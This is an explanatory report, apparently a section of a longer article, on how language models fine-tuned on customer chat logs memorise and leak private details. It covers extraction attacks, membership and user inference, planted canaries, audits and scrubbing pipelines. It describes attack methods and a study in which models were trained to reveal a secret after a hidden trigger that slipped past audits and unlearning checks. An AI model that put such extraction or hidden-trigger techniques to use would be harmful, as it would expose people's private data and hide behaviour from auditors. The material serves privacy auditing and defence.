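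Each number of copies had been tested on different details, and some of those details might have been easier to learn. To check, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B repeatedly on the same 50 details, varying the number of copies. It reproduced none of them with one copy of each, 36% with 5, 90% with 10 and 98% with 50. Training made three passes over the data, so a detail with 5 copies appeared 15 times.

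The two studies used the same Llama model and got very different results for details that appeared once in the training data. Noor and colleagues had about five times as much other training data, and *TRAP* found that smaller training sets lead to more memorisation. The details Noor and colleagues used were also less likely to be familiar from pre-training. A company can't use either study to determine how many times a detail can safely appear in its training data.

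#### Details that appear only in the input

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied private details that appeared in the prompts but not in the answers. A shop would be in a similar situation if it trained a model on answers that left out customers' details. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a form of LoRA on three collections: invented financial documents in seven languages, German pathology reports, and 26,306 discharge letters from a Munich hospital. The model learned to classify documents, extract facts about tumours, or write follow-up plans.

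Fine-tuning barely increased leakage. On the financial documents, the fine-tuned model completed 11.3% of the private details when given the 50 tokens before them, compared with 10.0% for the untuned model. The untuned model did this well because the documents contain many stock names, such as John Doe. On the hospital letters, with greedy decoding, the untuned model produced one correct name and five fine-tuned versions averaged 0.8. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the untuned model produced 25 correct names and the fine-tuned versions averaged 45.6. But these were mostly repeats, and the number of different names stayed at about 14.

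For some details, fine-tuning reduced the number of correct answers. The untuned model got 775 postcodes right in the hospital letters, and a fine-tuned one got 30. Szep and colleagues attribute drops like this to the loss of general guessing habits. A large count of correct answers can mean little unless it is compared with the untuned model's count. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was helping to recover lost data and counted any name that appeared anywhere in the letters. The fine-tuned model produced 46,186 matches, and the untuned model, which had never received the letters, produced 45,637.

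Repetition mattered much less here than in the other two studies. The number of times a name appeared in the hospital letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Names in the letterheads were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when Szep and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) about tenfold. They suggest that a detail's surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

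A simpler explanation is that the loss may have excluded the inputs, in which case repeating a name there would not directly train the model to reproduce it. Szep and colleagues don't state which tokens counted toward the loss. If the inputs did count, the experiment shows that a small model can be trained on private text many times and memorize little of it. If they didn't, it mainly shows the benefit of training only on answers.

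### Model size, training length and LoRA

Larger pre-trained models memorise more. Al Sahili and colleagues gave several models 50 tokens from each of 1,000 passages that appeared once in their pre-training data, and tested whether they produced the next 50 exactly. GPT-Neo with 125 million weights succeeded on 19.8% of the passages, the version with 1.3 billion on 50.8%, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, on 70.6%. The passages came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy, so the trend is more informative than the rates.

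The effect of model size is less clear once fine-tuning starts. In the tests by Szep and colleagues, larger models produced more correct names before fine-tuning, and training on the hospital letters didn't reliably increase the number. With the first letter given, the number of correct names fell from 90 to 70 for Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights and from 83 to 48 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, but rose for the smallest Llama. *TRAP* reports no consistent effect of size if training stops at the right time.

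During fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text, which the model doesn't train on, falls to a lowest point and then rises. Until that point, the model is mostly learning patterns that also hold for new chats. Afterwards, the loss on the training chats keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, because the model is learning details of particular chats. *TRAP* lists training beyond this point as a cause of memorisation, along with small training sets and high learning rates.

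In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) tracked the confidence of small, older models over 30 training passes through 10,000 medical sentences. In the first five passes, the models were about as confident on sentences they had trained on as on new ones. By the thirtieth pass, confidence on the two groups had visibly separated. Most sentences still left no measurable trace, with between 5% and 8% of the English and Italian ones doing so. An average over all users would therefore hide the few people at real risk.

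Stopping training before performance on new text gets worse doesn't protect details that appear often in the training data. Noor and colleagues chose their settings and the final version of each model by its performance on held-out tasks, without looking at leakage, and the models still leaked most of the heavily repeated details. Memorising a few hundred phone numbers among 75,000 examples hardly affects the average score on new text, so it doesn't cause the drop in score that usually signals when to stop.

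The language of the text may matter, but the evidence conflicts. Szep and colleagues found extraction rates in English and Spanish a few percentage points higher than in Italian. Mishra and colleagues found Italian text the easiest to extract and English the hardest when the prompt was five words long. They used a different pre-trained model for each language, so the models may explain the differences they found.

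All the extraction rates above for fine-tuned models come from LoRA or a variant of it. LoRA's small number of trainable weights doesn't prevent memorisation because private details contain very little information. Ten random digits carry about 33 bits, so the 2,000 phone numbers in the Enron test would need roughly 66,000 bits. Even the smallest LoRA in Thinking Machines' count can store far more.

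Making the LoRA wider has a modest effect on memorisation. Savine measured memorisation with a membership test, which is meant to distinguish training records from new ones, and found that memorisation increased with width before levelling off at a width of around 50. When Szep and colleagues widened their LoRA from 8 to 64, the total number of correct names stayed at 40, but the number of different names rose from 17 to 23.

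The choice of weight matrices seems to matter at least as much. In a language model's attention layers, the "query" matrices help determine which earlier tokens the model looks at, and the "value" matrices determine what information it takes from them. Savine found much more memorisation with a LoRA on the value matrices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the membership test scored 0.80 with a LoRA of width 1 on the value matrices and 0.68 with the same LoRA on the query matrices. Adapting the value matrices also tends to improve the model's performance, so a company that avoided them to protect privacy would probably get worse answers. Szep and colleagues and Noor and colleagues both say that full fine-tuning may behave differently from what they tested.

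### Recalling text from the original training

Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal private text that it learned earlier, even if the new training data doesn't contain that text. A model may have memorised someone's email address in pre-training and then lost the ability to produce it on request as later training changed its weights. The Janus study, first released in 2023, showed that fine-tuning on some real pairs of names and private details could restore a model's ability to produce other pairs it had learned before.

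Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sleeping Secrets* that fine-tuning can restore a model's recall of memorized pairs without using genuine ones. They trained six small models, the largest with about 4 billion weights, on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then on unrelated text, which made the pairs harder to recall. Next they asked each model for people's addresses and used LoRA to fine-tune it on the 50 answers it was most confident in, whether right or wrong. Tested on 100 of the original pairs, the models recalled between 6 and 21 more than before this fine-tuning. GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, went from 42 to 63. Fine-tuning on 50 genuine pairs instead brought back only about 3 more than that.

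Li and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuning just taught the models to guess better. Many addresses follow a company pattern, so a model can work some of them out from the name. They added the same LoRA to a version of GPT-2 Medium that had never trained on the 100 pairs. It got 13 right both before and after, while the version that had trained on them gained 21. The gain therefore depended on what the model had already learned. GPT-2 Medium still got 57 right when the 50 examples used only other people's names, so the people concerned didn't have to appear in the new data.

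Li and colleagues explain the effect by comparing two directions in which training can move the weights. Let g_S be the gradient for the new examples and g_T the gradient for the old, hard-to-recall pairs. One small training step on the new examples also lowers the loss on the old pairs if

⟨g_T, g_S⟩ > (β × η / 2) × ‖g_S‖²

Here η is the step size, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change during the step. The left side is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Producing one person's address from their name probably uses many of the same weights as producing another's, so training on a few people makes the model better at doing this for all of them. A lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model will output the complete address.

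The attack worked much less well on random pairings of names and details, where the name gives no hint of the answer. It also recovered almost nothing after unlearning, which trains a model not to produce particular text. The attacker must know what kind of detail to look for and be able to fine-tune the model, which is easy with open models. Li and colleagues did not study fine-tuning services that restrict what customers can do, leaving them for later work.

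Ordinary fine-tuning could have a similar effect by accident. Support chats are full of names next to email addresses, so training on them gives a model practice in the same skill. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on harmless facts also increases leaks. Its tests prompted the model for the Enron address of a named person and for a list of every Enron address it had memorized. If these results carry over to commercial models, a company that removes all private data from its own chats may still release a model that leaks more than the one it started from.

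### How close the experiments come to real chat logs

In most of these tests, the researchers prompted the model with the exact words that came before the private detail. A stranger trying to get Dana's address this way would have to type her message up to the number 17. A vaguer prompt, such as "Where should we send the lamp?", fits thousands of chats. If 5,000 customers' addresses had followed similar words equally often, the model's best prediction would give each a probability of about 1 in 5,000. The stranger might receive a real customer's address, but almost never Dana's, and would have no easy way to tell whether it was real. Barbero and colleagues extracted training questions from a model without knowing the words that came before them, but they couldn't choose which questions they got.

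The training sets in these experiments had tens of thousands of examples. Cursor trains on billions of tokens of usage data, so each record should have less effect on the model. But many companies train on smaller sets. Tencent got its large increase in accepted suggestions from 50,000 samples, and Keeta tried to teach its support model 280 corrections. The laboratory results apply best to a business like Dana's shop if it fine-tunes a model on a few thousand chats and trains on each one several times.

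Real logs also contain more repetition than they seem to. Some people sign every message with their name and phone number. A coding assistant may receive the same file with each request, so a password in that file could appear in hundreds of records within a week. Companies often split one conversation into several training examples, each beginning with everything said so far. If the loss covers the earlier messages too, the model trains ten times on an address that a customer gives at the start of a ten-turn chat. At ten copies, Noor and colleagues recovered most of the details from two of their four models. Deleting identical records wouldn't help, because the examples repeat the address without being identical.

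The largest model in these fine-tuning tests had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Larger models memorise more of their pre-training data, but the fine-tuning results don't show whether they would also memorise more of a company's chat logs. Commercial products may filter private details out of their answers, which would make leaks less frequent than in the tests, but more determined attackers could try many more prompts than the researchers did.

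Most of the extraction rates above are for names, email addresses and phone numbers, because a program can easily check whether such a string is right. A model can also reveal information without repeating anyone's exact words. If someone asked the shop's assistant about Dana Whitlock and it answered that she was staying with her sister after surgery, none of these tests would count the answer as a leak.

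## How can an attacker or an auditor tell whose chats were used?

Anyone who can measure how well a model predicts a text can estimate whether the company trained on that text, or on other writing by the same person, even if the model never repeats any of it. A membership inference test checks whether a particular text was in the training data, and a user inference test checks whether any of a given person's writing was. Attackers use these tests to learn about a person, and companies can use them to find out what releasing a model would reveal. Both use the same statistics, but a company also knows what was in the training data and can add made-up secrets to it beforehand.

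### Comparing two models on the same text

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so a low loss on Dana's message is some evidence that the shop trained on it. The loss alone is a poor guide, because easily predicted texts such as "Where is my parcel?" get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Attackers therefore compare this loss with the loss under a similar reference model that never trained on the text. For a fine-tuned model, the best reference is usually the pre-trained model it started from.

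Suppose the average loss per token on Dana's message is 3.1 under the pre-trained model and 2.4 under the shop's fine-tuned version, a drop of 0.7. If fine-tuning lowered the loss by only 0.5 on complaints the shop left out of training, the extra drop of 0.2 is evidence that Dana's message was included.

Real differences are often smaller than that. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, on 10,000 texts and compared them with 10,000 similar texts that it hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning lowered the loss per token by 0.393 on the training texts and by 0.331 on the others. Most of the improvement came from learning the vocabulary and style of the whole collection, which lowered the loss on both groups. The loss on a few technical terms also fell so much that it could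 hide the small difference between the groups.

To limit the effect of such terms, Chen and colleagues slide a window of a few tokens along the text and record only whether the fine-tuned model did better than the reference model inside it. The score is the share of windows in which it did, averaged over several window lengths. A very large improvement on one word affects only the windows that contain it. Over eleven datasets, this method reached an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. AUC is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text not used in training, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

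#### Why an average can mislead

Two tests can be equally accurate but reveal different amounts about individuals. For example, a company might have used the chats of 100 people but not those of another 100. One test gives the right answer for any given person 55% of the time. The other flags 10 of the people whose chats the company used and nobody else, so it is right about 110 of the 200 people, which is also 55%. An attacker can't rely on the first test's answer about any one person, but can be certain about the 10 people the second test flags.

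For this reason, researchers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only, say, 1% of the texts that weren't in the training data, then measure what share of the training texts it still catches. At 1%, Chen and colleagues' attack caught 14.6%, and the best earlier attack caught 5.2%. A test with an AUC of 0.839 can still miss about 85% of the training texts at this threshold.

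Membership inference has been much less successful on pre-trained models than on fine-tuned ones. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to fine-tuning's small datasets and repeated passes over the data, which also encourage memorisation.

Some results that looked good came from badly chosen comparison texts. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) trained a simple program to sort texts by the words in them, without using the language model. It reached an AUC of 0.97 on WikiMIA, a benchmark whose training texts describe older events than its other texts. On a benchmark that splits one collection at random, the same program scored only 0.65. A shop that trained on its spring chats and used its summer chats for comparison could make this mistake, since a word-counting program would tell them apart by mentions of seasonal products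 such as garden chairs.

The attack by Chen and colleagues also needs the model's probability for every token in a text the attacker supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, and some server software returns them, but companies increasingly withhold them. An outsider who gets only text can sample many answers and measure how closely they match the suspected original. Maricato tried this on the randomly split benchmark, and it raised the word-counting program's AUC by 0.009, which could be chance.

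### From one message to one person

An outsider rarely has Dana's chat with the shop, but a former partner may have years of her emails. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) showed in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* that such texts can be enough, even if none of them was in the training data. The attacker takes m texts by the person, x_1 to x_m, and calculates

score = (1/m) × Σ log [ p_tuned(x_i) / p_ref(x_i) ]

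where p_tuned and p_ref are the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the reference model give to a whole text. A high score means that fine-tuning made this person's writing easier to predict. That happens because people repeat themselves. They return to the same topics, mention the same relatives and sign off the same way, so training on some of a person's messages also lowers the loss on the rest.

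Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-Neo with 125 million weights, on emails from 136 senders at Enron, articles from 2,839 news websites and comments from 5,194 Reddit accounts. They treated each sender, website or account as one user. The AUC for detecting whether a user's text was used in fine-tuning was 0.88 for Enron, 0.66 for the news sites and 0.56 for Reddit. A model with 1.3 billion weights gave almost the same AUC on the news articles.

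Two things explain most of the variation between the datasets: how much of the training data came from one person, and how unusual that person's writing was. Kandpal and colleagues derive a limit for an ideal case in which both models have learned their training data perfectly and the reference lacks only this user's texts:

average score ≤ α × χ²

Here α is the user's share of the training data, and χ² measures how far the user's writing differs from everyone else's. If Dana's chat is one of 5,000, α is 0.0002, and her writing would have to be extremely unusual to give a noticeable score. Enron's senders, by contrast, each supplied a large share of a small collection, and emails are full of names and signatures.

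In an experiment with invented users, each user had one ten-token phrase that appeared in all of their articles. The attack's AUC was 0.77 with 100 articles per user in the training data, and close to guessing with five. Inserting a shared five-token phrase into the news articles also raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.69, so a customer who ends every message with the same signature is easier to detect. Stopping training early gave little protection, since the attack reached 95% of its final strength on the news articles after 5% of the training.

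Limiting how much data each person contributes, as OpenAI did with its cap of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT, therefore reduces this risk as well as the risk of manipulation. But a cap of 200 would not have protected these invented users, and a small company with few customers needs to keep most of its data.

#### Deciding when a score is high enough

A score of, say, 0.3 means nothing until the tester knows what scores people get when the company didn't use their chats. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, use people who are certain not to be in the training data, such as those who opened an account after the company trained the model. They calculate a score for each of these people in the same way as for the target and turn the comparison into a p-value:

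p = (1 + number of comparison people who score at least as high) / (1 + number of comparison people)

With 59 comparison people, the lowest possible p-value is 1/60, or about 1.7%. If the target and the comparison people are otherwise alike, flagging someone as a participant only when p is at most 5% will wrongly flag at most 5% of the people whose writing wasn't in the training data. The method also limits how much a single odd document can add to someone's score.

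They used the same small model as Kandpal and colleagues and added comments by developers of Chromium, the open-source browser project. None of the test texts had been in the training data.

| Data | One "user" is | AUC in the 2023 study | AUC in the 2026 study | Users caught at a 5% threshold, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | A sender | 0.88 | 0.83 | 11.3% |
| News articles | A website | 0.66 | 0.64 | 14.1% |
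| Reddit comments | An account | 0.56 | 0.65 | 8.8% |
| Chromium comments | A developer | – | 0.63 | 8.9% |

The two studies selected their users differently, so small differences between the AUC columns mean little. The last column shows that these tests are far from reliable. Even for Enron, where the AUC is high, a tester who allows few false positives catches only about one person in nine. Similarly, the older study's attack on Enron caught 27.9% of senders at a 5% false-positive rate but only 4.4%, probably three people out of 68, at 1%.

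### What participation alone can reveal

If someone finds out that Dana's chats were used to train a lamp shop's assistant, they learn that she bought something from the shop. If the product is a mental-health assistant, they learn that she sought help with her mental health, and if it serves only people with one illness, they learn her diagnosis. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned only on data from people with a rare disease. Removing every name and symptom from the chats would not prevent this, because knowing that her chats were used is enough to reveal the information.

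It is also statistically easier to tell whose chats were used to fine-tune a mental-health assistant than a lamp shop's assistant, whose users mostly write once, about parcels. Someone may talk to a mental-health assistant every evening for months, in their own words, about the same few people and worries, and the service may have only a few thousand users. One person's chats can then make up a larger share of the data, and their writing is more distinctive.

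How much an attacker learns depends on what they already suspected. Suppose a test catches 14% of participants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, about the best result in the table. An employer uses it to test work emails from 200 staff, four of whom have used the assistant. On average the test flags about 0.6 of those four and about 10 of the others, so roughly 95% of the people it flags never used the assistant. A careless employer could still treat everyone it flags as a patient. If a husband already thinks there is a 50% chance that his wife uses the assistant, a positive result raises that to 74% (0.14 / (0.14 + 0.05)).

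An attacker and an auditor would both need token probabilities from the model. A clinic or start-up makes these probabilities available to everyone if it publishes the weights of its fine-tuned model, but not if it offers only a chat window.

### Planting secrets to find

A company can check what its model memorises before anyone attacks it. It can add made-up secrets, called canaries, to the training data and then test whether the model has memorised them. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced exposure, the measure that most such tests use, and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing people's sentences in email.

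Dana's shop could invent a customer called Marlow Quist, choose a six-digit gate code at random, add a chat containing it to the log and fine-tune as usual. Afterwards the tester gives the model the text that came just before the code and calculates the probability of each of the million possible codes. Sorting them from most to least probable gives the rank of the planted code, and

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

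A planted six-digit code that ranks first has the maximum exposure, log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 its exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. A random code that was never in the training data is equally likely to land at any rank, so about half have an exposure below 1 bit and only about one in a thousand reaches 10 bits by chance. A group of canaries with a typical exposure of 10 bits is therefore clear evidence of memorisation, even if the model never writes out any of them.

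Conversely, a code can have the maximum exposure and still be unlikely to appear in an answer. If the model gives the planted code a probability of 1 in 10,000 and every other code 1 in 100 million, the planted code ranks first, but about 99% of the time the model writes something other than a code.

#### The result depends on the canary

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that small changes in the design of the test can move exposure from almost nothing to the maximum. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, on about 10,000 examples to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They mixed in canaries whose answers ended with a four-digit code, for which the maximum exposure is 13.29 bits. Only the answers counted towards the loss, and the researchers always hid the code from the input when they tested the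 finished model.

| Design of the canaries | Copies of each | Median exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Code visible in the customer's message during training | 64 | under 1.2 |
| Code hidden from the message during training | 16 | 13.29 |
| Hidden, all copies early in training | 8 | 3.68 |
| Hidden, all copies late in training | 8 | 13.29 |
| Hidden, no canaries with other numbers of copies | 4 | 3.36 |
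| Hidden, mixed with canaries that had other numbers of copies | 4 | 13.29 |

When the code was in the customer's message, the model learned to copy it and memorised almost nothing. If the researchers changed the code in the message, the model copied the new one. This supports the view that an assistant adds little risk by repeating an address from earlier in the chat. But a shop could pass an audit of its own model by putting the canary's code in both the question and the answer, even if real chats in which a support worker typed a number from an account page were still exposed.

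The effect of timing depends on how the learning rate changes during training. The two rows on timing come from runs with a constant rate. When the rate shrank towards the end, as in many training recipes, the pattern reversed, and median exposure was 8.76 bits for early canaries and 1.32 bits for late ones.

The last two rows are the hardest for an auditor to deal with. Canaries with four copies showed weak memorisation when they were the only canaries in the run, but the maximum when the run also included canaries with other numbers of copies. Real logs contain thousands of repeated details, and nobody controls how many times each one appears. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low result from one design is not enough reason to expect a low result from another, and they recommend testing with secrets visible, hidden and replaced.

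A canary must also be hard to guess. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) show that easily guessed secrets can cause false alarms, and calculate how many bits of randomness a secret needs before its appearance in an answer counts as evidence of a leak. The threshold was about 9 bits in a test on a small model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change a model. A birthday without the year falls short at about 8.5 bits, while a random six-digit code is well above the threshold. Guessing without access to the trained model recovered 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it.

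### A test before release

The most direct test is to sample answers and look for leaks. Suppose the shop's model answers 10,000 typical customer questions, and a search finds no private detail from the training chats in any of the answers. That doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If each answer has a chance p of containing a leak, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

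(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The upper limit on the leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean answers. For a shop with 300 chats a week, a limit of 0.03% means at most one leak every few months. For a product that gives ten million answers a day, the same limit allows 3,000 leaks a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one leak a day would take 30 million clean answers. Small tests prove very little. For example, nobody guessed any of the 39 canaries, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 7.4%.

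The calculation also assumes that the search catches every leak. If an exact-match search misses half of the leaks because the model reworded them, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

Even a perfect search doesn't measure the risk from deliberate attacks, because the limit applies only to questions like those in the sample, and an attacker can choose different ones. Suppose the model completes Dana's message with her sister's address once in every 1,000 attempts, but only when the prompt contains the first half of that message word for word. No ordinary customer would type that, so a sample of 10,000 or even 30 million ordinary questions would probably not reveal the leak. Someone who knew the first half and tried it 3,000 times would have a 95% chance of getting the address at least once.

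That person would still have to pick the right address out of 3,000 answers. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership inference helps with this step. They had a model write 20 continuations for each of many training passages, then used various membership scores to choose the one most likely to be genuine. The best scores did only slightly better than choosing the continuation the model gave the highest probability.

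To test for leaks under attack, the shop has to attack its own model, using prompts that contain the text before real private details and trying each prompt many times. If no private details leak, the test puts a limit on how often those attacks could succeed, but other attacks might still work.

### What audits miss

Audits usually report a single number, which can look fine even when particular people are badly exposed. Maricato took 500 documents from the pre-training data of Pythia-6.9B, each containing a real email address or phone number, and prompted the model 32 times with the text that came before that detail. He counted a leak only if the model produced the exact detail and didn't also produce it after unrelated text. By this standard, 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%) leaked, and the rate was about three times as high in code and configuration files as in ordinary prose. Yet on average,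 sampling had been almost useless for telling training texts from others. He argues that audits should report leaks document by document.

Scores that detect memorisation are also poor at predicting whose details will leak. Noor and colleagues tested this with the email addresses and phone numbers they had planted. In several of their models, the window-based test by Chen and colleagues separated planted details from unused ones with an AUC above 0.96. Its AUC for predicting which planted details the model would write out was 0.54, close to guessing. Exposure and plain loss did somewhat better, at 0.69. A company that checked only its 100 highest-scoring customers would therefore miss many of those at risk.

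Che and colleagues prove that a model can carry clear statistical traces of a secret and still be unable to reveal it, for example if training has narrowed the possibilities to 256 equally likely candidates. They also prove that a model can output a secret on request even though no test based on the loss detects it. They built examples of both. For the second, they fine-tuned two models of about 1.5 billion weights to output a secret after an unusual trigger phrase, without training them on the document the secret belonged to. The trigger produced the secret at least 98% of the time, while the text that came before the secret in its own document never did. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of the common membership tests detected between 8% and 23% at a 5% false-positive rate. No single audit they tried found every leak they had planted.

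Only someone who controls the training can hide a secret this way, and a shop has no reason to do it to its own customers. But a milder version could happen by accident. Dana's address might appear in both her complaint and a delivery note that a courier's system pasted into another chat. If the shop checks only whether the model can complete her complaint, it won't find out whether a prompt resembling the delivery note would reveal her address.

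Checks after a deletion have the same weakness. Che and colleagues ran two standard methods for making a model forget a text until a checking program reported that the secrets were gone. A secret the model had learned in its ordinary context was mostly gone; in one case, the recovery rate fell from 92% to 2%. The secret behind the trigger had passed the same check, but the trigger still produced it every time in three of the four runs and 81% of the time in the fourth.

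## Does removing names and numbers make chat logs safe?

Removing names and numbers makes chat logs safer, but it doesn't make them anonymous. Scrubbing removes or replaces personal details before training, which keeps most phone numbers and addresses out of the data. Scatter Lab skipped this step with the messages it used to train Iruda. But scrubbers miss some details, and the remaining text can be enough to identify the writer.

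### What people put in chats

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, used a commercial Microsoft Azure tool to look for personal details in 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. The tool flagged over 70% of them, although WildChat's makers had already used Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, to remove such details. That figure overstates the exposure, because most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, and many of the names may belong to fictional characters. Less common items, such as home and email addresses, were almost all correctly identified, and many belonged to real people. The tool also flagged details in 48% of translation requests, where they might not be expected. WildChat's makers later removed personal details from the collection again, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

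Newer studies suggest that most of what people reveal is not a name or a number. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of more than a thousand volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. Of those messages, 25.1% were about jobs and education, 18.7% about lifestyle and habits, and 11.6% about mood and personality. Only 2.0% contained personal identifiers, and 1.9% contained account credentials. Similarly, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports explicit personal health information in 38,165 of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations (21.3%), but a patient number or similar clinical identifier in only 632.

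Chats also contain details about people who never used the product. Dana told the shop where her sister lives. In WildChat, one user asked for a recommendation letter and included the student's marks, and others pasted in private emails from work. The student and the colleagues had no account, so they couldn't opt out in the settings. Limiting how much data each user contributes doesn't protect them either, because ten people in an office may each paste in the same email about a colleague.

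Other details identify someone only in combination. Suppose, using invented proportions, that one in 500 people in a city of 100,000 had a hip operation this year. That makes 200 people, of whom 100 are women. If one in 20 of those women is staying with her sister, five are left. A neighbour who reads that a woman in the city wanted a lamp sent to her sister's flat after a hip operation needs only one more detail to be sure who she is. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a British standard for health data that counts a dataset as anonymous only if each person's recorded details fit at least five people. It also cites a well-known estimate from 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

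### A scrubbing pipeline, step by step

The first step is usually to search for patterns, such as an @ sign between two strings of letters or a long run of digits. This is fast and works well on details in a standard format, but it misses a phone number that a customer spells out in words. It can also delete harmless text that fits the same pattern. For example, deleting part numbers that look like phone numbers would make an assistant that handles spare parts less useful.

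A trained tagger is a model that labels private passages. In April 2026, OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop (OpenAI, 2026). It has eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For every token, it calculates the probability of each of 33 labels. Each category has four labels, for the start, middle, end or whole of a passage, and one more label marks text that isn't private. The software then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so an address can't have a middle without a start.

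In Dana's chat, such a tagger should find her name and "17 Alder Lane, Norwich". It would leave in the hip operation and the sister, which belong to none of the eight categories. It would also leave in a pet's name, which people often use to recover passwords, as Mireshghallah and Li point out.

Privacy Filter found 98% of the private text in a standard benchmark. On invented legal and medical questions it found 79.5%, and more than half of what it flagged there was not private by that dataset's rules. After further training on a tenth of that dataset, it found 96%. It also relies heavily on nearby clues, finding 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" but only 32% of those that stood alone. In a support chat, the assistant often asks for a number and the customer types only the digits, so scrubbing each message separately would leave Privacy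 Filter without the clue it needs.

The third step replaces what the tagger found. *LLM-PBE* (2024) describes two kinds of replacement, a placeholder such as "[NAME]" or a random alternative, so that "Mike" becomes "John". Placeholders are simple, but a model that trains on them may start writing "[NAME]" to customers. Invented values keep the text natural, and if the model memorises one, it hasn't memorised real information. They also hide the scrubber's mistakes, since a stranger can't tell a missed name from an invented one. The software has to use the same invented name throughout a chat, or the conversation stops making sense, but using it across all of a person's chats would make those chats easier to link.

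Either method can remove useful facts. In an example OpenAI published with Privacy Filter, the tool removes a product's launch date from an email along with the sender's name and phone number. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work, and states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

Removing duplicates comes fourth. It helps because a model memorises repeated details more readily. Software can delete identical chats and long passages that recur, such as email signatures, but this also removes information about how common each request is. If 3,000 customers ask where their parcel is and the company keeps one copy, the question appears in the training data as often as one that a single customer asked. Krčo and colleagues also note research in which models memorised text from copies that differed considerably, which a search for exact duplicates would miss.

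The company can then drop whole conversations on sensitive subjects. A filter for health information like the one in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* would remove about a fifth of the log. When Mireshghallah and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels for sensitive topics by hand, 87% were right, so roughly one in eight flagged chats would be removed by mistake. The model would also be trained least on chats with customers who are ill, in debt or grieving, the people a clumsy answer harms most.

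The last step limits how many chats each user contributes, so the company has to keep an account label on every chat until this step is done. For a product with many users, the limit probably does little harm to the model, since data from many people tends to train a better model than the same amount from a few. The harm is greater for a small company with a few heavy users.

### What gets through

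Even a very accurate scrubber leaves many identifiers in a large log. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations with two identifiers each, and its scrubber finds 97% of the 200,000. The 6,000 it misses stay in the training data, spread across about 5,900 conversations if the misses are random. At 99% the scrubber would leave 2,000, and at 99.9% it would leave 200.

The 97% is realistic for names in clinical notes, according to *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023), but the figure for hospital care unit numbers was 80%. At that rate, the same log would keep 40,000 identifiers.

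Taggers do worse on names that were rare in their training data, so the same people are repeatedly exposed. A second scrubber with the same 97% rate would cut the 6,000 to 180 only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, and two taggers tend to struggle with the same unusual names. Repetition also makes a miss more likely. If Dana's address appears ten times in the log and the scrubber has a 97% chance of catching each copy, it has only a 74% chance of catching all ten.

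#### Leakage from a model trained on scrubbed text

Lukas and colleagues also tested what scrubbing does to a trained model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, once with the original text and once after replacing every detail their taggers found with a mask. They then attacked both models:

| Test | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personal details extracted by sampling | 23% | 0% |
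| Correct guesses of a masked detail, without a list | 18% | 0% |
| Correct guesses of a masked detail, from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the training text and to search the model's output for leaks. A name that the taggers missed in the court cases would probably be missed in the output too. The last row, which doesn't depend on the taggers, shows that the model still retained clear traces of particular sentences after scrubbing.

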